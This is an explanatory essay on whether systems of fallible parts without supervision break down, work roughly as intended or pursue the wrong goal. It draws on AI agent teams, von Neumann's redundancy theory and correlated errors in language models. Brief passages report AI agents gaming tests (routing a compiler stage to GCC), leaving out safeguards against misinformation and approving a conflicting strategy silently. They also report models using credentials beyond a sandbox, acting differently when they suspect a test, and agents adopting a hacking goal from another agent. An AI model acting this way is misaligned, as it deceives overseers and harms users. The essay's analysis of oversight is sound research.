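# Do complex systems built from imperfect components without meta-level control fail or behave as intended?

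## What does the question mean, and why is it asked about AI?

Most large systems, from computers to companies, consist of parts that each do a limited job fairly well. Some also have a process that monitors the parts and intervenes when they go wrong, but many don't. The question is whether a complex system of fallible parts, with nothing inside it supervising them, tends to break down, do roughly what its designers meant, or work well at something nobody intended. This has become a practical question in AI because developers now build software with teams of AI agents, which are language models that use tools and work through multiple steps without waiting for a person.

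In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described such a team. Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had sixteen agents, each a copy of the company's model Claude, write a C compiler, a program that turns C source code into instructions a processor can run. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and merged its changes into a shared version. An agent claimed a task by putting a small text file in a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced one of them to pick another. The agents ran test suites to check their code. No agent directed the others, and Carlini set up no process for managing high-level goals. Each agent usually took up whichever problem seemed most obvious next.

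After two weeks and just under $20,000, the team had written 100,000 lines of code. The compiler could build a bootable Linux for three processor families, and it passed 99% of the tests in most standard suites. But the code it produced ran less efficiently than code from GCC, an established free compiler, even with GCC's optimisations switched off, and by the end new features and bug fixes frequently broke things that had worked.

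A component is a part of a system with its own job, such as one of Carlini's agents, a logic gate, a program module, a step in a chain of reasoning, or a person on a team. A component can be imperfect because it sometimes errs, like an agent whose bug fix breaks another agent's feature. It can also be imperfect because its job only approximates what the whole system needs, even if it does that job faultlessly. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a house-building system that assigns the stairs to a subsystem whose only goal is good stairs. The house may still be bad even if the subsystem builds excellent stairs.

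That example comes from agent foundations, the theoretical study of what reasoning and goal-directed systems are. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes the field as trying to understand agents, a real-world phenomenon, by almost exclusively mathematical or philosophical methods. Its researchers are interested in components because, as Demski and Garrabrant put it, there is no atomic act of thinking, so any intelligence has to come from parts that are not themselves intelligent. The question therefore arises inside a single AI as well as in a team. It also underlay a 2017 dispute over what a capable AI would do if its designers did not understand its reasoning.

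### Three ways it can end

Carlini's project nearly stalled halfway. While the agents had hundreds of separate tests to pass, each could work on a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes, so sixteen agents achieved no more than one would have. Carlini fixed this by having GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and leaving the rest to the new compiler, so that different agents ran into different bugs.

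Without that change the project might have ended in breakdown, where a system does nothing useful or visibly malfunctions. This happened for a while at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how developers there gave their agents equal status and a shared file for claiming tasks. Agents held their claims too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three. A better claiming mechanism fixed some of this, but the agents still avoided difficult work and made small, safe changes, staying busy for long periods without making progress.

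Carlini's compiler is an approximate success, a system that does roughly what its designers intended, with tolerable errors. Which errors are tolerable depends on the use. The compiler is a remarkable demonstration, but Carlini says it is not yet a drop-in replacement for a real one.

The remaining outcome is competent misdirection, in which the system works well at something its designers did not intend. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests for this reason. Agents work towards passing the tests, and unless the tests are nearly perfect, he warns, "Claude will solve the wrong problem." Suppose the tests had checked only whether compiled programs ran correctly, and the agents had found it easiest to pass each file to GCC. Every test could have passed with GCC doing all the compiling. This did happen to a small extent. The agents could not write code compact enough for one early stage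 of starting Linux on x86 processors, so their compiler uses GCC for that stage, which Carlini calls cheating.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller case. In one task, AI agents had to write a news recommender that would pick fifty articles and collect as many views as possible. The pool included articles that fact-checkers had labelled as misinformation, which the researchers had set up to draw more views on average. In 30 of 50 runs, a single Claude agent combined a language model's predictions with hard-coded safeguards, such as a filter for sensational keywords. Teams of agents running on the same Claude model mostly left such safeguards out. Their recommenders collected more views and recommended more misinformation.

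Whether that counts as misdirection depends on whose intentions are at stake. The teams delivered the views they were asked for, but they departed from Anthropic's published account of how Claude should behave. The same model followed that account more closely when it worked alone, though not every model the researchers tried showed such a gap. "As intended" has to include what designers want but would never think to write into a task, or many bad results will count as successes.

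Asking only whether a system fails or behaves as intended leaves out misdirection, the outcome that worries AI safety researchers. A broken system is usually easy to notice and less able to do harm, while a misdirected system keeps all its abilities. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that "the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb," depending on its goal. It also cites a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The goal came from another AI agent, not a human.

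### What "without meta-level control" rules out

A system without a supervisor can still have a good deal of protection against error, so it helps to distinguish four arrangements that people easily confuse.

The simplest arrangement has no correction, so each component's output goes straight into the result, mistakes included. Carlini's team of sixteen agents would have worked this way if he had removed the tests and task files and let the agents overwrite one another's work.

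With the tests and files back in place, the team has built-in correction, meaning fixed rules or structure that limit errors without any part reasoning about the others. In a simple voting system, for example, three sensors measure the same temperature, and a circuit passes on the reading that at least two of them share. Carlini added another such rule late in the project, when new features had begun to break old ones. This was an automatic check meant to block any change that broke existing code. A check like that works the same way whichever agent made the change and whatever the agent was trying to do. It does not test whether the agents are building the right features.

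A coordinator assigns work to other components and combines or checks their results. Lin reports that Cursor solved most of its problems by separating roles. Planner agents explored the code and created tasks, worker agents carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Coordinators now run far larger teams. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that one model, Claude Fable 5.2, coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days while they wrote a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder.

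Meta-level control is a process that examines how the other components are working and can redirect, correct or stop them. The software teams that Shen and colleagues studied had a coordinator but no such process. A project manager split the brief into tickets, and the coding agents had to get one another's approval before finishing a ticket, but nothing in the team examined how the splitting and approving were going. Constraints that the manager left out of a ticket tended to be lost, and reviewers tended to run the existing tests and then approve. In one run, an agent asked another agent to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm itself, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict.

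A meta-level controller could have compared the tickets with everything the work was supposed to respect, found what was missing, and sent the work back. But the line between systems with and without meta-level control is not sharp. Cursor's judge could stop a run, which is a small piece of meta-level control.

A controller is also built from components that can be imperfect. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent with one subsystem that forms beliefs and another that acts, using those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the acting subsystem becomes much more capable than the other, it may start to deceive it, because a false belief that things are going well would count as success. They conclude that an agent should not rely on outsmarting its own intelligent parts unless its designers have a strong explanation of why it always could.

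Human oversight from outside the system is something else again, and it can accompany any of these arrangements. If a system has no correction, a person can still inspect what comes out and throw it away, but the system will go on making the same errors. Built-in checks run on every change at any hour, and they catch only the faults that their author thought of. A coordinator pursues the task it has, whereas a person outside can decide that the task was a mistake. Meta-level control comes nearest to what a human overseer does. But it belongs to the system, so it can act at every step and at machine speed, and when it goes wrong the system has gone wrong, which is a reason for somebody outside to keep watching it. (A person who must approve every change before it goes in is really a component.)

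This distinction affects how much we should conclude from the compiler. None of the sixteen agents controlled the others, but Carlini watched for their mistakes, designed new tests when he found some, and rebuilt the test set-up when the agents got stuck on the kernel. We can't tell from one project how much of the success was due to him.

### What depends on the answer

An AI system may do well in every test its developers give it. How much this should reassure them depends on what usually happens to badly organised systems. If such systems usually break, a working AI is some evidence of sound design, because an unsound one would probably have failed already. If they usually work roughly as intended, developers can manage without a perfect theory of how the parts fit together. If they can work competently toward the wrong goal, the AI may be doing the same, and its good test results are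 weak evidence that it is doing what its developers intended.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the point more exact. Let S mean that the design is sound and W that the system works well in tests. Then

P(S | W) / P(not S | W) = [P(W | S) / P(W | not S)] × [P(S) / P(not S)]

The left side gives the odds that the design is sound after the tests, and the last fraction gives the odds before them. The test results enter only through the middle fraction, which compares how often sound and unsound designs do well. In an invented example, the odds start even and sound designs pass 90% of the time. A pass then raises the odds of soundness to nine to one if unsound designs pass 10% of the time, but only to nine to eight, or about 53%, if they pass 80% of the time.

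That 80% could have two explanations. Unsound designs might pass so often because they do more or less what their designers want, or because they are good at something else that looks the same in the tests. A developer who has only the test results cannot tell which, unless one of the tests happens to cover a case where the two would lead to different behavior.

Greater capability may make this harder. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that behavioural success becomes "an increasingly weak signal of alignment" as AI systems improve. Alignment is the fit between a system's aims and what people want from it. A system with the wrong aims may behave well because good behaviour is useful to it.

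Anthropic's recent test results show the difficulty. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off test environment. Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The new model also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The improvement may well be genuine, but some of it could come from the model behaving better when it suspects a test, and the percentages alone are not enough to tell how much.

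Demski and Garrabrant consider a theoretical extreme of the problem, in which a program must only ever print 1, a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and nobody can read the code. They ask how many 1s an observer would have to see before trusting the program. Some programs of a given length L print 1 forever, and others print it for a long time and then print 0. Let BB(L) be the longest that any program in the second group takes to print a 0. To be completely sure of a random program of length L, the observer must see BB(L) ones. BB(L) is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function, meaning any function a computer can calculate. Averaging over all programs of length L does not help, because their number grows only exponentially, and BB(L) divided by an exponential still outgrows every computable function.

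Real developers are better placed than this observer because they do not pick programs at random, can often inspect some of what they have built, and would accept much less than certainty. The proof limits what they can learn from testing alone.

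## Do small errors in the parts add up to failure of the whole?

They do if nothing corrects them. Consider a chain of n steps in which every step must succeed for the result to be right. Each step errs with probability e, and the errors are independent, so one component's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is

(1 − e)^n

If e is 1%, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about 0.004% of the time, or roughly once in 23,000 attempts. The chance of success falls to one half after about 0.69/e steps, which is 69 steps here, so making a chain twice as long with the same reliability requires halving the error rate of its components.

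The formula counts every error as fatal. That is too harsh for a signal with only two values, because a second error can flip a wrong value back. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, worked through this case with a memory cell that flips by mistake with probability ε in each cycle. If ρ_s is the chance that the cell is right after s cycles, then

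ρ_s − ½ = (1 − 2ε)^s (ρ_0 − ½)

With ε at 1%, a cell that starts out right is still right about 57% of the time after 100 cycles, and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, after 1,000. Von Neumann stressed that the problem with such errors is more that the output loses all connection to the input than that it is false. The system breaks down, but random, independent errors have no tendency to pull it towards some other task.

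### Voting

Now let three components carry out each step, with a voter that passes on the majority answer and, for the moment, never errs. A step goes wrong if exactly two components err (there are three possible pairs, each with probability e²(1 − e)) or if all three do (probability e³). Together that makes

3e² − 2e³

For components that err 1% of the time, this is about 0.03% per step. With five components, three have to err at once, and the figure drops to about 0.001%. The same illustration then looks like this:

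| Components per step | Error per step | 100 steps succeed | 1,000 steps succeed | 10,000 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically never |
| 3 | 0.03% | 97% | 74% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

This is the simplest form of built-in correction. In an early analysis of triple redundancy, Lyons pointed out that the copied part can be anything from a single gate to a complete computer.

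But a fixed number of copies only slows the accumulation of errors. Once a vote goes wrong, every component in the next step starts from the same wrong value, so no later vote can correct it. A real voter can also err.

### When the voter errs too

Von Neumann gave the voter an error probability of its own, ε, and supposed that each of its three inputs is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. The majority of the inputs is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, as before. Call this Θ. The voter's output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the voter works, which has probability (1 − ε)Θ, or if the majority is right and the voter errs, which has probability ε(1 − Θ). The error after the vote is therefore

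η′ = (1 − ε)Θ + ε(1 − Θ) = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The output of one stage is an input to the next, so the formula applies over and over. With ε at 1%, a signal that starts out wrong 20% of the time is wrong about 11% of the time after one vote, then 4.4%, then 1.6%, and it settles near 1.03%. A perfect signal gets slightly worse and settles at the same figure. To find that figure in general, set η′ equal to η. One solution is ½, and the useful one is

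η₀ = ½ (1 − √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))) ≈ ε + 3ε²

The ε term comes from the last voter, because no later component can correct its errors. The 3ε² term is roughly the chance that two of the three voters before it are wrong at the same time.

The error therefore stays near 1.03% however deep the circuit is. After 10,000 stages the signal is still right about 99% of the time, compared with 5% for three-way voting with a single perfect voter. The imperfect voters do better because there are more of them. The formula holds only if every voter receives three inputs with independent errors, so each input has to come from its own copy of everything upstream, including earlier voters. When a vote goes wrong in one copy, the other two outvote it at the next stage.

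This works only while ε is below 1/6, or about 17%. Above that, the expression under the square root is negative and the only level left is ½. If each voter errs 20% of the time, a signal that starts out perfect is wrong 20% of the time after one vote, 26% after two and 30% after three. The error rate keeps rising towards 50% because each vote adds more error than it removes.

### Circuits that also compute

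So far the circuit has only carried a value along. Computing is harder, because the inputs to a computing gate may properly differ, and then an error in any one of them can spoil the output. For a gate with three inputs the error can rise to ε + 3η. Von Neumann's answer was to alternate, with a layer of voting before each layer of computing. The error stays bounded if the voting takes away at least as much as the computing puts in:

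ε + 3[ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)] ≤ η

This has a usable solution only if ε is below about 0.73%. The 1% components of the running example can therefore preserve a value indefinitely but are not reliable enough to compute by this method. For a final error of 2%, the components may err only 0.41% of the time.

Von Neumann wrote that the 0.73% had "no absolute significance", since extra rounds of voting would relax it, whereas 1/6 was essential to the method. In *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, Hajek and Weller (1991) proved that 1/6 is the true limit for formulas with three-input gates. Formulas are circuits where each gate's output goes to only one other gate. If the gates err less than 1/6 of the time, some formula can compute any given function reliably. At 1/6 or above, some functions cannot be computed reliably by any such formula. The proof that reliable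 computation is possible below 1/6 assumes that the error rate is constant and precisely known. If the designer knows only an upper bound on the error rate, the limit lies somewhere between about 8.4% and 16.7%.

"Reliable" also has a weak meaning in these theorems. As Evans and Schulman (2003) explain in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, the output only has to be more likely right than wrong, by some fixed margin, on every input. If voters err 16% of the time, just inside the limit, the error settles at about 38% by von Neumann's formula. That is better than a coin toss but too high for most uses. Evans and Schulman also worked out the exact limit for gates with any odd number of inputs, which rises to about 23% with five inputs and approaches 50% as the number grows.

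### Multiplexing

Separate copies have two serious defects. The answer can never be more reliable than the last gate, and every added layer roughly triples the number of components. Von Neumann estimated that a calculation 160 layers deep would take about 2 × 10^76 components, somewhat more than the supposed number of electrons in the universe.

His better method, multiplexing, replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires and each gate with N gates working in parallel, so that no single wire or gate decides the answer. A bundle counts as a yes if at least 93% of its wires carry a pulse and as a no if at most 7% do. Anything in between is a malfunction. The gates can make a bundle less clearly a yes or a no, so a restoring stage follows them. In the version built from voters, each outgoing wire takes the majority value of three incoming wires. A bundle with pulses on 10% of its wires then comes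 out with about 2.8%, and one with 90% comes out with about 97.2%.

The wires have to be shuffled at random between stages. Otherwise, wires that split from a common source would meet again at the same voter, all carrying the same error. Von Neumann warned that without shuffling, errors could persist and build up in a circuit with feedback.

He worked out the numbers for NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1 and can be combined to build any logic circuit. The method tolerates error rates up to 1.07%. For gates that err once in 200 operations, his formula gives a multiplexed gate a failure probability of about 3% with 1,000 wires per bundle, about 6 in a million with 5,000, and about 3 in ten billion with 10,000. The 1.07% limit is specific to his method; *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* (Evans and Pippenger, 1998) puts the exact limit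 for formulas of two-input NAND gates at about 8.86%.

One of von Neumann's examples is a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating every five microseconds. If each tube failed once in 200 operations on average, the unprotected machine would make about 2.5 million errors a second. Multiplexed 14,000 times, it would run for an average of eight hours between errors, and making the bundles 25% larger would make it about 1,600 times more reliable. He still considered the technique impractical with the hardware of his day.

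### What reliability costs

For some functions, even a better design can't avoid most of these extra gates. In 1977 Roland Dobrushin and S. I. Ortyukov published an argument that the number of extra gates certain functions need grows with the size of the problem. In *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks*, Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991) identified two faulty steps in that argument, replaced them, and proved the result for parity, the function that determines whether the number of 1s among n bits is odd.

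Without noise, computing the parity of n bits takes about n gates. Changing any single bit reverses the answer, so the circuit has to protect every bit from noise. The proof treats part of each gate's noise as noise on its input wires, so that each wire is wrong with some probability δ. If a bit enters the circuit on m wires, all m are wrong with probability δ^m, and then the rest of the circuit can't recover the bit. With n bits to protect, δ^m has to shrink roughly as fast as 1/n, so m has to grow like log n. The whole circuit therefore needs on the order of n log n gates.

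If δ is 1% and every bit has three wires, all three of a bit's wires are wrong one time in a million. This causes little harm with 1,000 bits, but with a million bits the parity comes out wrong at least 43% of the time, however good the rest of the circuit is.

In *Lower bounds for the complexity of reliable Boolean circuits with noisy gates*, Gács and Gál (1994) extended the result to every function with many sensitive inputs. They proved that reliable computation takes at least on the order of s log s gates, where s is the function's sensitivity, the largest number of bits on any one input that would each reverse the answer if changed alone. The AND of n bits, for example, has sensitivity n, because when all the bits are 1, changing any of them reverses the answer.

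A logarithm grows slowly, so this increase is tolerable, and Dobrushin and Ortyukov showed in another 1977 paper that no function needs more than a logarithmic factor. Nicholas Pippenger showed that almost all functions need only a constant factor, according to Gál's *Combinatorial Methods in Boolean Function Complexity*. That result has limited practical use, because almost all functions of n bits need about 2^n/n gates even without noise. For 100 bits, that is more than 10^28 gates, too many for anyone to build.

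### Correction without a wiring plan

Von Neumann's circuits have no controller, but they have an intricate wiring plan, and he assumed that the wiring never fails. Peter Gács (1986), in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, objected that such a plan doesn't fit into three-dimensional space with wires of constant length, and that longer wires are less reliable. He wanted to get reliability from a cellular automaton, a regular array of identical cells in which each cell updates its state by a fixed rule that depends only on its own state and those of its near neighbours. Every cell occasionally makes an error, and no cell is specially placed to direct the others.

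The obvious way to preserve one bit is to start every cell with the same value and have each cell repeatedly take the majority value among itself and its neighbours. This fails in a single row of cells. Suppose errors produce a run of three 1s in a row of 0s. The 1 at each end has another 1 beside it, so the two form a majority and it stays 1. The 0 just outside each end has a 0 on its far side, so it stays 0. The rule can remove single errors but not longer runs, or islands, and new errors make the ends of an island move at random. An island eventually vanishes this way, but the expected time is infinite, and many others appear in the meantime (Gács, 2023, *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*).

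In two dimensions, the mathematician Andrei Toom found a simple rule that works, in which each cell takes the majority value of itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. At the north-east corner of a square island of wrong values, both neighbours lie outside the island, so they outvote the corner cell. Correcting that cell exposes new corners, and the island wears away. A majority vote among a cell and all four of its neighbours would leave the square unchanged, because a corner cell and its two neighbours inside the island make up three of the five votes. Toom's rule preserves the stored bit even if all the errors push towards the wrong value, provided they are rare enough.

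For years Toom's rule looked like an isolated case. *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata* (2025) proves that most lopsided forms of local majority voting also preserve a bit in two dimensions, and describes further rules, found by machine learning, that correct errors in other ways. This kind of reliability is therefore less rare than it seemed, though it still depends on the choice of neighbourhood. Computing also requires much more than storing a bit, and Toom's rule on its own stores only one, as *Quantum Memory and Autonomous Computation in Two Dimensions* (2026) notes.

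Gács's 1986 paper resolved the remaining hard case, a single row of cells. It showed that a one-dimensional array can retain information about its starting state indefinitely even when any cell can err in any way, which many mathematicians had suspected was impossible. In his construction, the cells form blocks, and each block simulates one cell of the same kind of array. The simulated cells form blocks in turn, and so on. A cluster of errors too large for one level to repair is a smaller fault at a higher level, where it can be repaired by the same method. The array can also carry out arbitrary computations, and the extra space and time grow only as a power of the logarithm of the computation's size.

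The blocks exist only as patterns in the cells' states, so errors damage the blocks' organisation as well as their data. *Fixed Point Constructions in Tilings and Cellular Automata* (2021) highlights the awkward case in which a long run of errors happens to resemble a valid structure. Gács's rules have to rebuild the blocks continually. His later construction, in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* (2018), can recover from disorder of any size and content.

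It also needs no central clock. In Toom's rule and in the 1986 construction, all the cells update at the same instant. Some rules that work this way fail when each cell updates at its own random times. In *Renormalization for Robust Memory without Synchronization*, Chakraborty and Lee (2026) studied rules that remove an island by spreading it sideways while wearing it down from above and below. They proved that one such rule keeps its bit without a clock in two dimensions, even if the errors favour one value. That rule fails in three dimensions, so they devised another that works in both two and three.

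These arrays have no controller in any ordinary sense, but the one-dimensional array needs a great deal of structure to do a controller's work. Gács argued that protecting even one bit in a row of cells requires carrying information over long distances, so the cells must divide the labour and have some way of repairing that division. He thought that some of the principles resembled those of biological or social organisation.

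### What the theorems assume

Von Neumann called his assumption about errors unrealistic. He gave every component the same constant error rate, but a real component's rate may depend on its inputs and history and may differ from its neighbour's. The results can hold under weaker assumptions than independent errors. Gács's 1986 proof requires only that the chance of errors at k given places and times be at most p^k, for some small p. But if one cause makes all three copies fail together, a vote among them can't correct the error. Deliberate sabotage is worse, since, as Gál points out, an adversary who can choose which gates fail can make the circuit fail by choosing the output gate. Her circuits tolerate an adversary who corrupts a small fraction of the gates at every level, provided the last few levels are safe and some wrong answers are acceptable.

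Error correction also needs fixed values to restore. Voting works on a yes-or-no signal because any drift from 0 or 1 is recognisably an error. Von Neumann considered using a bundle of wires to represent a continuous quantity, such as the fraction of its wires that carry a pulse. With about 20,000 wires, each operation then adds an error of up to about 1%, and after a moderate number of operations the values look like random numbers. He suggested allowing only a set of fixed levels and pushing every value back to the nearest one, which makes the signal discrete again. This method can't correct a component whose output is always slightly off if there are no fixed levels to return it to.

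The theorems also take the right answer as given. Von Neumann's procedure starts with a design that would compute the desired function if every component were perfect, then adds redundancy. It does not test whether that function was worth computing. If the original design computes the wrong function, multiplexing makes the machine compute it extremely reliably. In Demski and Garrabrant's house, having three subsystems vote on the stairs would make the stairs sounder but leave the house as bad as before.

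Someone also has to build in the redundancy. Having many parts isn't enough, because parts with different jobs can't outvote one another. Carlini's sixteen agents usually worked on different tasks, so there were no other versions of an agent's work to outvote its mistakes. When all sixteen worked on the same kernel bug, they produced many versions but had no vote to choose among them.

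## Can parts that are each good enough still make a system that fails?

Yes, and it can happen in two ways. Components can make the same mistake, so that a vote among them confirms it instead of correcting it. Or each component can do its job properly, but the system fails because of how they affect one another.

The earlier figure of 0.03% for a vote among three components that each err 1% of the time applies only if their errors are independent. If a tenth of each component's errors instead come from a cause common to all three, such as an ambiguous line in their instructions, all three err together 0.1% of the time, and voting cannot correct those errors. The other 0.9% are independent, and voting cuts them to about 0.02%. The vote is therefore wrong about 0.12% of the time, four times as often as before. Using five components, or even a thousand, would lower this only to about 0.10%.

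In general, if each component errs with probability e and a fraction β of its errors is common to all three, the voted error is roughly

βe + 3(1 − β)²e²

As components improve, the 3(1 − β)²e² term shrinks much faster than the βe term, so shared errors raise the vote's error rate by a larger factor. If components err only 0.1% of the time but still share a tenth of their errors, the vote is wrong about 34 times as often as it would be with independent errors.

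Errors can also coincide just because some inputs are harder than others. David Eckhardt and Larry Lee worked this out for software in 1985. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two programs written separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)², and the average of this over all inputs is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If errors were independent, the chance that two programs both fail on the same input would be just (E[θ])², where θ is the chance that a program fails on a given input. The variance of θ adds to this, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is rarely true. Suppose 2% of inputs are hard, and each program independently has a 50% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the rest. Each program is then wrong 1% of the time. A three-way vote is also wrong on half of the hard inputs, so it is no more reliable than a single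 program. If each program instead fails on 80% of the hard inputs, the vote is wrong on about 90% of them, which is worse than a single program.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority result. Its promised reliability depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

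Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read up to 100 radar points, check fifteen conditions, most of them geometrical, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter the same faults out of all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million more random inputs and compared the results with a reference program's.

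Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would predict about 126 such inputs. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

Some of the mistakes were easy to understand afterwards. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by computing the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180 degrees. One program failed 231 times for this reason and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. The common faults turned up at both universities, so the students had not just picked them up from the same teachers.

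Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students objected that the student programmers had worked too casually and without a prescribed method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that such a small task left little room for diversity. They also cited their own experiment, which produced six programs. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

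Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults misses the point. A vote compares outputs, and two quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA researchers had tested for independence. A NASA-led group did test for it, with twenty programs built by a method close to UCLA's, and also found that failures were not independent. Knight and Leveson seem to have had much the stronger argument on independence itself. But Cai, Lyu and Vouk, one of whom (Lyu) had been among the critics, still called fault correlation a debatable topic in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

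Knight and Leveson found that voting made failures much rarer, but not as rare as the theory of independent failures predicted. Their single programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while voting systems of three programs failed on about 0.004%, a roughly seventeenfold improvement. If the same programs had failed independently, the systems would have failed on only about 0.0001% of inputs, so the actual rate was more than thirty times the predicted one. That difference matters for an aircraft whose designers have relied on the theory.

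*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It combined 23 language models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected. Many of the programs had the same geometrical error. They needed to find the smallest circle containing three points, but they used the circle passing through all three, which can be larger.

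Voting helped here too. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three failed 131 times. But more than half of the individual failures came from one bad program, which any two others could outvote. Where two members of a group shared the circle mistake, voting barely helped, and the worst groups failed 419 times. Changing the programming language or the agent did not reliably remove the shared mistake.

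### Do language models make the same mistakes?

When two language models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they pick the same wrong answer much more often than chance would suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on two leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, the models agreed 60% of the time on average, where random choice would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models and usually more options, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. Accurate models also agreed more than weak ones, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

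A simple count of agreements would have been misleading, because two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on most questions even if they have nothing in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers. The measure of similarity takes account of how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree by chance, and of how much probability each model gives to each answer.

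Voting is less reliable when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5%. Much as in the invented example earlier, most of the voters got some questions wrong. Errors in von Neumann's circuits turned the output into noise, whereas these errors produce a clear, widely supported answer that is wrong.

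For forecasts, researchers can express the loss as a number of independent forecasters. If N forecasters have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 between agents running on the same model, so ten of them are worth about 1.4. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2%.

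Using models from different developers may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82. By the same formula, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, since an unlikely event that happens makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But this also affects human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3.

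Studies disagree about whether stronger models make more similar errors. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of that gain. These results agree with the other studies. But the stronger models were less similar to other models in which tests they failed than the weak models were, whereas Kim and Goel both found that strong models err more alike.

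The difference may lie in what each team counted. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, far fewer than the ways a program can fail. Those wrong answers are often written to be tempting, and strong models may fall only for the most tempting ones. Answer keys also contain mistakes, and when a key is wrong, two good models that both find the true answer are counted as making the same error. The models that Kim and Goel tested are also at least a year and a half old, so their trend may or may not have continued.

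*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises the more general objection that "too much" agreement depends on what one compares it with. Two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will look alike even if nothing else connects them. This matters more for explaining why models agree, and for deciding whether more varied training would help, than for deciding whether to trust a vote. Eckhardt and Lee's formula implies that uneven difficulty alone is enough to make a vote less reliable than it would be if the voters failed independently.

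### When one model checks another

Developers increasingly use one model to judge another's work. When both models make the same mistake, the judge accepts the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each company as a judge in place of the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked them down wherever they were right and it was wrong.

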